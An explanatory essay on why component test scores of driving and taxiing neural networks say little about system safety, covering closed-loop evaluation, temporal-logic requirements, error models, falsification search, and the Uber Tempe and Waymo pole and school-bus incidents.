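# Testing a learned perception or planning component against the specification of the system it belongs to

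## Components, systems and specifications

Self-driving cars and some experimental aircraft rely on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. One network may pick out the pedestrians in a camera image, which is part of perception, or estimating the state of the world. Another may choose the car's path for the next few seconds, which is planning. Each network is a component of a larger machine, and developers usually test it alone. They run it on images or recordings that people have labelled with the right answers, and count how often its output matches.

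A system-level specification states precisely what the whole machine must or must not do in its environment. For example, a car must not hit anyone, and an aircraft must stay on the taxiway. These are the requirements that matter to passengers and bystanders, but a good score on a component's test does not establish that the system meets them, and the step between the two is easy to leave out. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) quote two sample claims from an earlier template for safety arguments. One is a limit on a car's crashes per million miles. The other is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument leading from the 87% to the crash rate.

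### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) models these systems in four parts. In its example of an aircraft that taxis by camera, the sensor is the camera, which captures the actual situation as an image. The perception network estimates the aircraft's position on the taxiway from that image. A controller turns the estimate into a steering command. The aircraft's dynamics, the physics of how it rolls and turns, determine how the command changes its position, and the camera takes the next image from there.

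Real cars have more parts. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reproduces a typical architecture in which eight separate vision components send their outputs to a stage that merges them. Planners then use the merged output to decide where the car should go, and a controller works out how to steer it there. Some experimental cars instead use a single network that computes the steering angle from the camera image. The environment around the car includes the road, the light, and other people, who may react to what the car does.

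In all of these designs, a component's output changes the machine's motion and therefore the component's next input, which makes the system a closed loop. If the taxiing network estimates that the aircraft is a metre to the left of its true position, the controller steers right, and the next image differs from the one the camera would have taken had the estimate been correct. Open-loop evaluation scores a component on recorded inputs, which its outputs cannot change. Closed-loop evaluation scores the whole machine while the component's outputs drive it, in simulation or in the real world.

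### System, environment, property

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a system meets a stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have in that environment. The output is yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails.

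For an automatic emergency brake, the system is the camera, the network, the braking software and the car. The environment is the road and whatever may appear on it, and the property might be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects while moving. All three are hard to supply to a verifier. Most realistic perception networks are too large for exact analysis, and some have billions of parameters. It may be impossible even to list the variables that a model of rush-hour traffic should contain. The traditional remedy is to let the modelled environment do anything nobody has ruled out, but then the verifier reports many crashes that could never happen, such as one in which every surrounding car swerves at once.

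The scheme is also useful for ordinary testing, because it shows what a test leaves out. In a test on labelled images, the system is only the network, the environment is just a fixed list of images, and the property is only agreement with the labels.

### Data in place of a definition

A conventional component has a written functional specification that an engineer can check the code against. For example, a brake controller must reach a given pressure within a given time. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent specification for a network that detects pedestrians. The network's input is an array of perhaps several million numbers, and the specification would have to define which arrays depict a pedestrian, including one who is half hidden behind a van, in a wheelchair, or forty pixels tall in the rain.

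Partial properties can be specified, and Seshia, Desai and colleagues collect several in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. For example, the answer should stay the same when an object shifts or grows within the image, or when the pixels change by less than some small amount. These properties are useful but far from defining the correct answer, since a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies both.

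According to the National Academies report, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which takes the place of a definition. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. For an input that lies between two training examples, safety rests on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the answer should lie between the two examples' labels. The report acknowledges that "between" is an informal notion here.

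Because of such gaps, one system that was supposed to tell bears from dogs turned out to rely on the snow in the background. Training also tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, because that lowers the average error. Test data, too, stand in for the missing definition, and they often come from the same collection as the training data. If neither set has images of wheelchairs in fog, the network can miss them without lowering its test score.

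The National Academies report distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. Learner-centric evaluation measures the quality of an individual model, and so of the learning algorithm that produced it. Application-centric evaluation measures how an integrated system performs in the environment where people will use it. According to the report, machine-learning research concentrates on evaluating models, usually for accuracy alone, and methods for evaluating whole applications are largely undeveloped. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had already proposed in 2017 that the exact specification be written for the whole system rather than the component.

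### Why a good component score settles so little

Average scores count errors equally even when their consequences differ. A detector's recall is the share of real objects that it reports. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes another safety-weighted score, makes the same point about precision, the share of reported objects that are real.

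The timing of errors matters at least as much. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when an obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead. If the car can brake at 7 m/s², it needs 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 m to stop, so it can travel another 24 m, or about 1.6 s, before it must brake. A camera running at 10 frames a second delivers 15 full frames in that time. On the generous assumption that a single detection triggers full braking at once, the car fails to stop in time only if the detector misses the obstacle in all 15 frames.

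Two detectors that both score 95% per frame can lead to very different crash rates. If a detector misses 5% of frames, each independently of the others, it misses all 15 frames of an approach with probability 0.05¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small for any road test to confirm. Another detector might work perfectly in 95% of approaches and miss every frame in the remaining 5%, perhaps because some obstacles have a surface it cannot detect. With that detector, the car crashes in one approach out of twenty.

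Most real detectors presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to fill in the range is to keep the overall miss rate at 5% and vary the chance that a missed frame is followed by another miss:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Chance of missing all 15 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | about 1 frame | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 frames | about 1 in 330,000 |
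| 90% | 10 frames | about 1 in 90 |
| 100% | the whole approach | 1 in 20 |

The per-frame score is 95% in every row.

There are good reasons to expect errors to cluster. Salay and colleagues contrast errors due to rain or snow, which one can treat as independent from frame to frame, with errors due to the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which last as long as the car is there. Kaul and colleagues found long runs of errors when they ran current detectors on public driving recordings. In one case, a detector that combines camera and laser data had no match for a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another, a laser-based system tracked a nonexistent object about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Their matching rule counts an object as missed if the nearest available detection is more than 2 m off, so a planner might have coped with some of these misses. Even so,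 one can't safely assume the independence that the figure of 0.05¹⁵ depends on.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how perception errors affect a complete driving program. They removed the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and fed the rest the true positions of objects from a simulator, with deliberate errors added. In one set of runs, the car followed another vehicle towards a red light while that vehicle dropped out of the data at random. They controlled the share of frames with a detection separately from the typical length of the gaps. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with infrequent detections as long as the gaps were short. Because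 the errors were artificial, the experiment measures one driving program's sensitivity to such errors, not how real detectors fail.

In another set of runs, a pedestrian crossed the road. The detector was perfect in every frame, so a frame-by-frame detection score would have been 100%. The fault was in the tracking, the step that links detections over time, which sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this error approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake.

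A recording also cannot reproduce feedback. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks from a public competition that steer a car directly from camera images. They tested each network twice in 90 simulated scenarios. On images generated without the network's involvement, a network passed if its average steering error was below 2.5°. When the network steered, it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two results disagreed in 45.5%, 60.0% and 63.3% of the scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed on the fixed images and failed when it steered. In one of these 150 cases, the error was under 1° on every image, but the car ended more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane because small errors added up. Errors cannot add up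 on fixed images, since each new image shows the road from where the car ought to be.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for road or weather conditions in which offline testing would be enough, but found no rule that predicted agreement between offline and simulator results with more than 71% accuracy. The networks were old and drove poorly, each failing at least 72 of the 90 scenarios when it steered in the simulator, so we can infer little about a current car from the percentages. However, small errors would accumulate with any network that steers the car, because the accumulation comes from the geometry of steering.

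Whether a component is adequate also depends on code that its developers may not control. In the earlier example, the car brakes at 7 m/s². If another team limits braking to 4 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, the stopping distance grows to 28 m, which leaves 12 m, or 7 frames, to detect the obstacle. For the detector with independent misses, the chance of failure rises from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the detector and its score have not changed.

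Finally, the test data may not resemble the data the machine receives in use, a problem known in machine learning as distribution shift. Training images may leave out some of the conditions in which the machine will operate, or may come from a simulator whose images differ from real ones. The frequency of situations can also change. A detector that is less accurate on cyclists because its training city had few of them will make more errors in a city full of bicycles, even if every street resembles those in the training data.

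### Requirements as formulas

Checking a whole machine by computer requires a property that a computer can evaluate. Much of the work on cars and aircraft uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Seshia, Desai and colleagues write the requirement for an emergency brake in it. With a minimum distance of 5 m, it becomes:

**G** (moving ⇒ *d* > 5)

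**G** stands for "globally", meaning at every moment of the run, and *d* is the distance in metres from the car to the nearest object. The formula means that this distance must exceed 5 m whenever the car is moving. A stationary car can therefore stand close to the one in front. The 5 m figure is only illustrative, since cars on city streets pass parked vehicles more closely than that. The formula has no term for the network or for pixels.

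A run either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but STL also defines a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from violating the requirement. For "always *d* > 5", it is the smallest value of *d* − 5 during the run. If a log gives successive distances of 12 m, 7 m and 6 m, the margins are 7, 2 and 1, so the robustness value is 1 and the car met the requirement by 1 m. If the last distance had been 4 m, the robustness value would be −1, and the negative sign indicates a violation. Testers can use the robustness value to rank runs that all passed, and a program searching for failures can use it to tell whether a change to the scenario has brought the car closer to failure.

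### Describing a component by its errors

The distance *d* in the formula is the actual distance, not the network's estimate of it. Ground truth is the actual state of the world, against which testers compare a component's estimate. A simulator provides it at no extra cost, but obtaining it on a real road or taxiway means paying for extra instruments or human annotators.

Comparing a perception component's output with ground truth avoids the need to define the correct output in terms of pixels. Mitra and colleagues observe that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colours, but easy to require that a network's estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre be close to the real distance. An error model describes how a component's output differs from ground truth. Some error models specify a set of possible errors, such as an estimate that is always within 30 cm of the truth,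 or within 60 cm when the sun is low. Others specify probabilities, such as a network that detects a pedestrian 95% of the time and reports nothing 5% of the time.

Piazzoni and colleagues express the idea in two short equations: the planner receives the true state of the world plus an error, and the car's response is the driving policy applied to that sum. One can therefore replace the camera and the network with a model of the error, and study the rest of the machine by simulation or proof without generating images. The result is only as good as the error model. *Perception Error Model for Virtual Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, or *PEM* (2023), lists four influences that the model's designer should consider: where the object is relative to the car, the object's own properties such as size and material, whether something else hides it, and how errors develop over time. "Misses 5% of frames"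 includes none of these, so it fits every row of the table above.

Existing methods handle time less well than any other influence. Many of the techniques that Mitra and colleagues survey treat each image separately, as though the network's error on one frame had no bearing on the next. The survey lists this as an open problem, along with retraining. Developers keep updating their networks as new data arrive, and each update can change the errors already measured.

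An error model is also valid only for the conditions in which it was measured. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of place, weather, light and traffic conditions in which it is meant to work, for example motorways in daylight and good weather. Outside the ODD, neither the error model nor any conclusion drawn from it applies, so the system has to recognise when it is leaving. The National Academies report notes that this is difficult because a car may have to judge fog or failing light from its camera images, using a learned component that makes errors of its own.

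## Three failures on the road: Tempe, a utility pole and school buses

A system can also fail well inside its ODD. Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, tested in Tempe, Arizona, on roads it had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night, and in any weather except heavy rain and snow. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its cars was within all these limits when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue.

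The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radars, cameras, a laser scanner (lidar) and its own driving software. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses this data to reconstruct how the software interpreted the pedestrian from moment to moment.

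### Tempe: a pedestrian under changing labels

The software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. It tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
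| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. Each label had a typical goal, so the software normally expected a "vehicle" in a traffic lane to drive along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history.

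The predictions in the table follow from these rules. At 4.2 s the label changed to "vehicle", the history was gone, and the software predicted no movement. By 3.9 s the label had lasted long enough for the software to predict a path, but it predicted the path of a vehicle driving straight up the road beside the car. At 1.5 s the software classified the object as unknown, stationary and partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it on the right, the side she was walking towards. Piazzoni and colleagues later produced a similar failure in simulation, when tracking errors kept Apollo from estimating a pedestrian's speed.

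The lane widths the NTSB recorded imply that she covered about 30 feet (9 m) in those 5.6 seconds, an average of roughly 1.6 m/s. A much simpler predictor that ignored labels and extended the line through her last few positions would probably have put her in the car's lane well before the 1.2 s mark.

A correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still use her observed speed to predict that she would cross, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian. People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross elsewhere. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

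It is less clear why the system never classified her correctly. At one point the NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. Elsewhere it treats the misclassification as a separate and expected limitation, since identifying objects is hard for any such system.

### What a test of the detector would have shown

As the car approached the pedestrian, the detector would have done very well on a test that scored only whether it reported an object where there was one, since it detected the pedestrian from 107 m away until impact. It would have been wrong throughout on a test that also scored its labels. That test would have exposed a real weakness if the test set included people pushing bicycles across the road at night. But neither test would have revealed that changing an object's label erased its tracking history, because that rule was in the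 software that used the labels.

The order of the errors also matters. Suppose a detector runs at 10 frames a second and labels a pedestrian correctly in 80% of frames over five seconds. If the ten wrong frames all come in the first second, the path predictor gets four seconds of unbroken history. If every fifth frame is wrong, the history never grows beyond four frames, or 0.4 s. Missed detections are dangerous when they persist, but under Uber's relabelling rule, scattered labelling errors would do more harm than the same number in a row.

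So an error model for this detector would need to include how often the label changes, as well as how often it is wrong. A tester would know to include the changes only after reading the path predictor's rules.

### Tempe: braking, and the safeguards behind it

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact, too late to avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Those limits capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase (jerk) at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes need 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained.

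Uber had also added a one-second delay for cases where avoiding a collision required braking beyond either limit. During the delay, the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. If the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits after the delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

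In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 s before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the delay alone did not cause the collision. If the car had begun braking immediately, but within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. To stop in time within those limits, it had to begin braking about 2.2 s before impact. By then the software had been tracking her for 3.4 s, and a correct prediction at any point in that period would have left room to stop. The crash therefore implies that, at this speed and with these braking limits, the component must predict the correct path at least 2.2 s before impact, a deadline that a labelling score does not test.

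The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have prevented the crash, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the result probably overstates the system's performance. However, Thatcham Research in the UK replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

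The operator was the remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 s before impact, looked up about 1 s before, and began to steer 0.02 s before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017. It switched to one after installing the tablet, which simplified the second person's job of logging unusual events, and it said the change let it put more test cars on the road.

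The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The NTSB did not list the detector as a contributing factor. It faulted Uber for not managing the risk from the system's limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian, but regarded such limitations as normal in a system under development. On this view, the failure was building the rest of the system as though the detector's labels would be right.

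Uber changed several of these things before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It also solved the incompatibility with Volvo's emergency braking by moving its radars to another frequency, and left that braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 s before the original impact, predicted her crossing, and braked in time. Because that version got both the label and the path right, we cannot tell from the simulation whether fixing the path prediction alone would have saved her.

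### A utility pole with a low damage score

Uber's software at least tried to avoid the pedestrian once it had placed her in the car's path. Six years later, on 21 May 2024, a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a wooden utility pole that its software had apparently classed as not worth avoiding. The taxi was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt.

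Waymo recalled the software and map used by 672 vehicles. The account comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. According to Waymo, a collision with a pole or similar permanent object could happen only if four things were true together:

- The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
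- The perception system had given the object a low "damage score".
- The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing. The name and the conditions suggest that it is an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, and that the planner uses it to decide what the car must avoid. The software probably needs some score of this kind to determine which objects the car may touch, because a car that braked hard for every plastic bag and leaf would endanger the traffic behind it.

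The number then acts as a requirement. A specification might state that the car must not hit anything, but the planner follows a different rule, roughly that the car must not hit anything with a high enough score. That rule allows the car to hit any object the perception system scores too low, which in Phoenix included a utility pole. The exception could arise without anyone writing it down, and a reader of the specification would not have found it there.

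A standard detection test would not have caught this. The detector could have earned full marks by reporting the pole in every frame with the right position and size. The damage score would need its own test, and someone would have to decide the correct score for each type of object, because images have no ground truth for how much a collision would matter.

Testing the whole car would not necessarily have caught the fault either. In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), safety researcher Phil Koopman guesses that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and asks how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's list of conditions suggests part of an answer. A hard edge in the map, a path a little further from the pole, or a dustbin beside it would each have kept the car away, so on most drives the wrong score would have had no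 visible effect. The affected software and maps went back to March 2022. A simple check of the score the component gives to a pole could have found the fault at any time in those two years, if anyone had written down what the score should be.

Waymo corrected the software and the map, and all affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June 2024. A spokesperson described the problem to The Robot Report as "a mapping and software issue". The recall report lists the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported". The public record therefore shows that the score was too low, but not why the perception system assigned it or whether it had scored other poles the same way.

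### School buses: a written rule that the cars still broke

The requirement for stopped school buses is explicit in law. According to a summary by the law firm Reyes Law, Texas requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. They must stay stopped until the bus moves off, its driver signals them to proceed, or the signals turn off. This rule is easy to formalise compared with most traffic rules.

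On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the far side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought other such incidents had likely occurred. Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, notes that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents by late November.

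Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, explains the behaviour. The software had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

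The cars in these cases had detected the bus, since by Waymo's account they were "stopped or stopping" for it. A test of bus detection would therefore have found nothing wrong, and a test of the new prediction method might not have either. Waymo gives no accuracy figures for the old or the new method, and the new one may well have been more accurate on average. Even a correct prediction that the bus was about to pull away could have led the car to move. The fault lay in how the software ranked two reasonable aims, staying out of the way and staying stopped, and the change in one component exposed it.

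As a remedy, Waymo changed the ranking so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over remaining stopped for a bus with active signals. It decided on the change on 30 October and finished installing it on 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The recall report describes a mechanism for the defect but leaves the field for the cause blank, and Waymo does not explain why its testing of the August release missed the defect.

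A similar problem with priorities appeared in 2026. In June, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gave two possible reasons why its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The cars could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the zone, or both.

### After the fix

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed its software fixes were sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Incidents continued. The best documented took place in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the company finished installing the fix, and involved a remote worker.

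The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus during the same stop.

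This failure has a different structure from the one in the recall. The agent was asked about the state of the world, so for those few seconds a person was part of the perception system. The car was right to stop and, as far as the sequence shows, moved only because it received a wrong answer. An error model for the system would have to include how often remote staff make this mistake, which tests of the network on labelled images cannot measure. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see, and it assigns no probable cause.

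In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for the criteria that the software or remote assistance uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. The letter also shows that a written rule leaves choices to whoever counts the violations. NHTSA's definition of the behaviour covers passing a bus while its stop arm is extended or while it is preparing to load passengers, for example when the arm has just begun to extend. NHTSA could therefore count an incident even if the car was already too close to stop when the arm began to move.

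The NTSB was also looking into incidents on 14 January and 25 March 2026, the latter reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Then, in November, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also try to establish what caused the incidents.

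That majority is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between the end of that replacement and the query. If the weekly rate had not changed, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix. A bare majority would mean that the weekly rate fell by about four fifths. These estimates ignore school holidays and changes in how much the cars drove, and they assume that NHTSA counted incidents up to November. The totals would help settle this, but NHTSA has marked them confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which examined the filing.

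The company says it has made "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) reports the same claim about citations in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If the claim is accurate, it suggests that changes made after the recall helped. But citations undercount violations, because someone has to see the car pass the bus and issue one. In the first event on Waymo's own list, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the extended stop arm. The company found this event through its own monitoring, and it did not lead to a citation.

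## An emergency brake with an image classifier: searching for the errors that cause crashes

The faults in Uber's and Waymo's software were discovered on public roads. Engineers can also look for such faults beforehand by simulating the whole machine and searching for a run that violates its specification. This is called falsification, and according to Seshia and colleagues, industry already used simulation-based falsification for conventional automotive systems. A camera makes the search much harder because it must then cover every image the camera might deliver. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 values, and almost all of them look like noise.

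Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid this problem for an automatic emergency brake by first working out when the network's output matters, then looking for errors only in those cases. The method is "compositional" because it analyses the network and the rest of the car separately and then combines the results.

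### The region of uncertainty

The simulated car approaches a stationary vehicle. Within 30 m, radar measures the distance. Beyond that, the brake relies on a camera and an image classifier, a network that labels each image "car" or "no car". When the label is "car", the system warns the driver to brake, and brakes by itself if the driver does not. The specification is that the distance to the vehicle always stays above zero. Each run starts at a speed between 0 and 40 mph and a distance between 0 and 60 m.

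The method has five steps:

1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one. Simulate the car from many combinations of speed and distance, and record which of them end in a crash. This needs no images, since the simulator knows that a vehicle is there.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Pick out the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one. They form the region of uncertainty.
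4. Search the real classifier for errors on images that match this region.
5. Rerun the full system, real classifier included, with the images it got wrong.

If the rerun produces no crash, the tester can revise the region and repeat the search until they find a crash or run out of computing time.

Outside the region, a better classifier would not change whether the car crashes. The car stops in time from some starting conditions even if the classifier is wrong about every image. In the remaining cases it crashes even with perfect perception, because it is moving too fast and is too close or because the brake is faulty.

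The region is complete only if constant error is at least as dangerous as occasional error. That is plausible for a simple brake, but it can fail in software like Uber's, where each change of label erased a tracking history that a constant wrong label would have preserved. In such a system, step 2 could mark a starting condition as safe even though intermittent errors from there would cause a crash. Dreossi and colleagues also describe a version that skips step 2 and treats every starting condition that is safe with the perfect classifier as uncertain. This avoids the problem but leaves a larger region to search.

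### Varying an image along three axes

Step 4 still involves far too many images, so Dreossi and colleagues vary only three things: the car's lateral position in the picture, its distance, and the brightness. A program draws the car on a fixed desert-highway background. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each image, so each image is a point in a cube. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left and close, and the picture is dark. At (1, 1, 1) the car is on the right and far away, and the picture is bright.

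Random points in a cube form clusters and leave gaps, so a random search can miss an error that lies in a gap. The method therefore uses sequences that spread points more evenly. One of them, the Halton sequence, takes the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in base 2, reverses their digits and puts them after the binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, with each new value in one of the widest gaps left by the earlier ones. Each axis of the cube uses a different prime number as its base. A tester can stop at any time and still have covered the cube fairly evenly.

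For the emergency brake, Dreossi and colleagues used a similar sequence to pick 1,000 images. They ran two classifiers on them, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, a general image collection, rather than on driving data. They then interpolated between the results to map where each network fails. On 300 new images, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results 8.7% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time. The map can therefore help choose where to look, but confirming a failure requires the rerun in step 5.

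AlexNet tended to detect cars in either lane but miss those in the middle of the road, perhaps because it was trained on few pictures of cars there. Inception-v3 missed fewer cars overall but made an isolated error among correct answers.

### Harmful and harmless misclassifications

One starting condition in the region of uncertainty was 25 mph at 40 m. According to the map, AlexNet would miss a car at that distance if the car was near the middle of the road in a dark picture. Dreossi and colleagues reran the full system with such a picture and got a robustness value of −24.60. For this specification, the robustness value is the smallest distance to the vehicle during the run so, taken literally, the simulated car ended up 24.6 m beyond the point of impact, presumably because the model does not simulate the collision.

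They published eight such results for AlexNet:

| Starting speed and distance | Position of the car in the picture | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | middle | −24.60 | crash |
| 27 mph, 45 m | middle | −23.86 | crash |
| 27 mph, 45 m | far right | +9.09 | no crash |
| 31 mph, 56 m | middle | −24.38 | crash |
| 31 mph, 56 m | far left | +12.41 | no crash |
| 28 mph, 50 m | not given | +9.93 | no crash |
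| 24 mph, 35 m | not given | +7.40 | no crash |
| 25 mph, 45 m | not given | +7.67 | no crash |

The two matched pairs are the best evidence that the classifier caused the crashes. Within each pair, speed, distance and brightness are the same, and only the car's lateral position differs. Moving the car to where AlexNet detects it prevents the crash.

The misclassifications in the last three rows were harmless, but Dreossi and colleagues do not explain why. AlexNet may have detected the vehicle a little later, while there was still time to brake, whereas the always-wrong classifier of step 2 misses it throughout the approach.

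Inception-v3's isolated error was harmless because the picture showed a car 4.88 m away, and at that distance the brake uses radar and ignores the camera. The system crashed from speeds of 4 mph and above, the same as with a perfect classifier.

That last result also suggests that the modelled brake is a poor one. A car that brakes at 7 m/s², the figure used in the earlier examples, stops from 4 mph in about 23 cm, so a brake that cannot prevent a crash from almost 5 m away must act very late or very gently. From 40 mph, the highest speed in the study, the same car would stop in 23 m. If the radar triggered full braking at 30 m with a delay of less than 0.4 s, the car would stop in every run that began beyond the radar's range, whatever the classifier's output. The region of uncertainty would then be empty, and all of AlexNet's errors would be harmless. The region therefore depends on the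 brake as much as on the network, and we can learn little about production cars from the one in this study.

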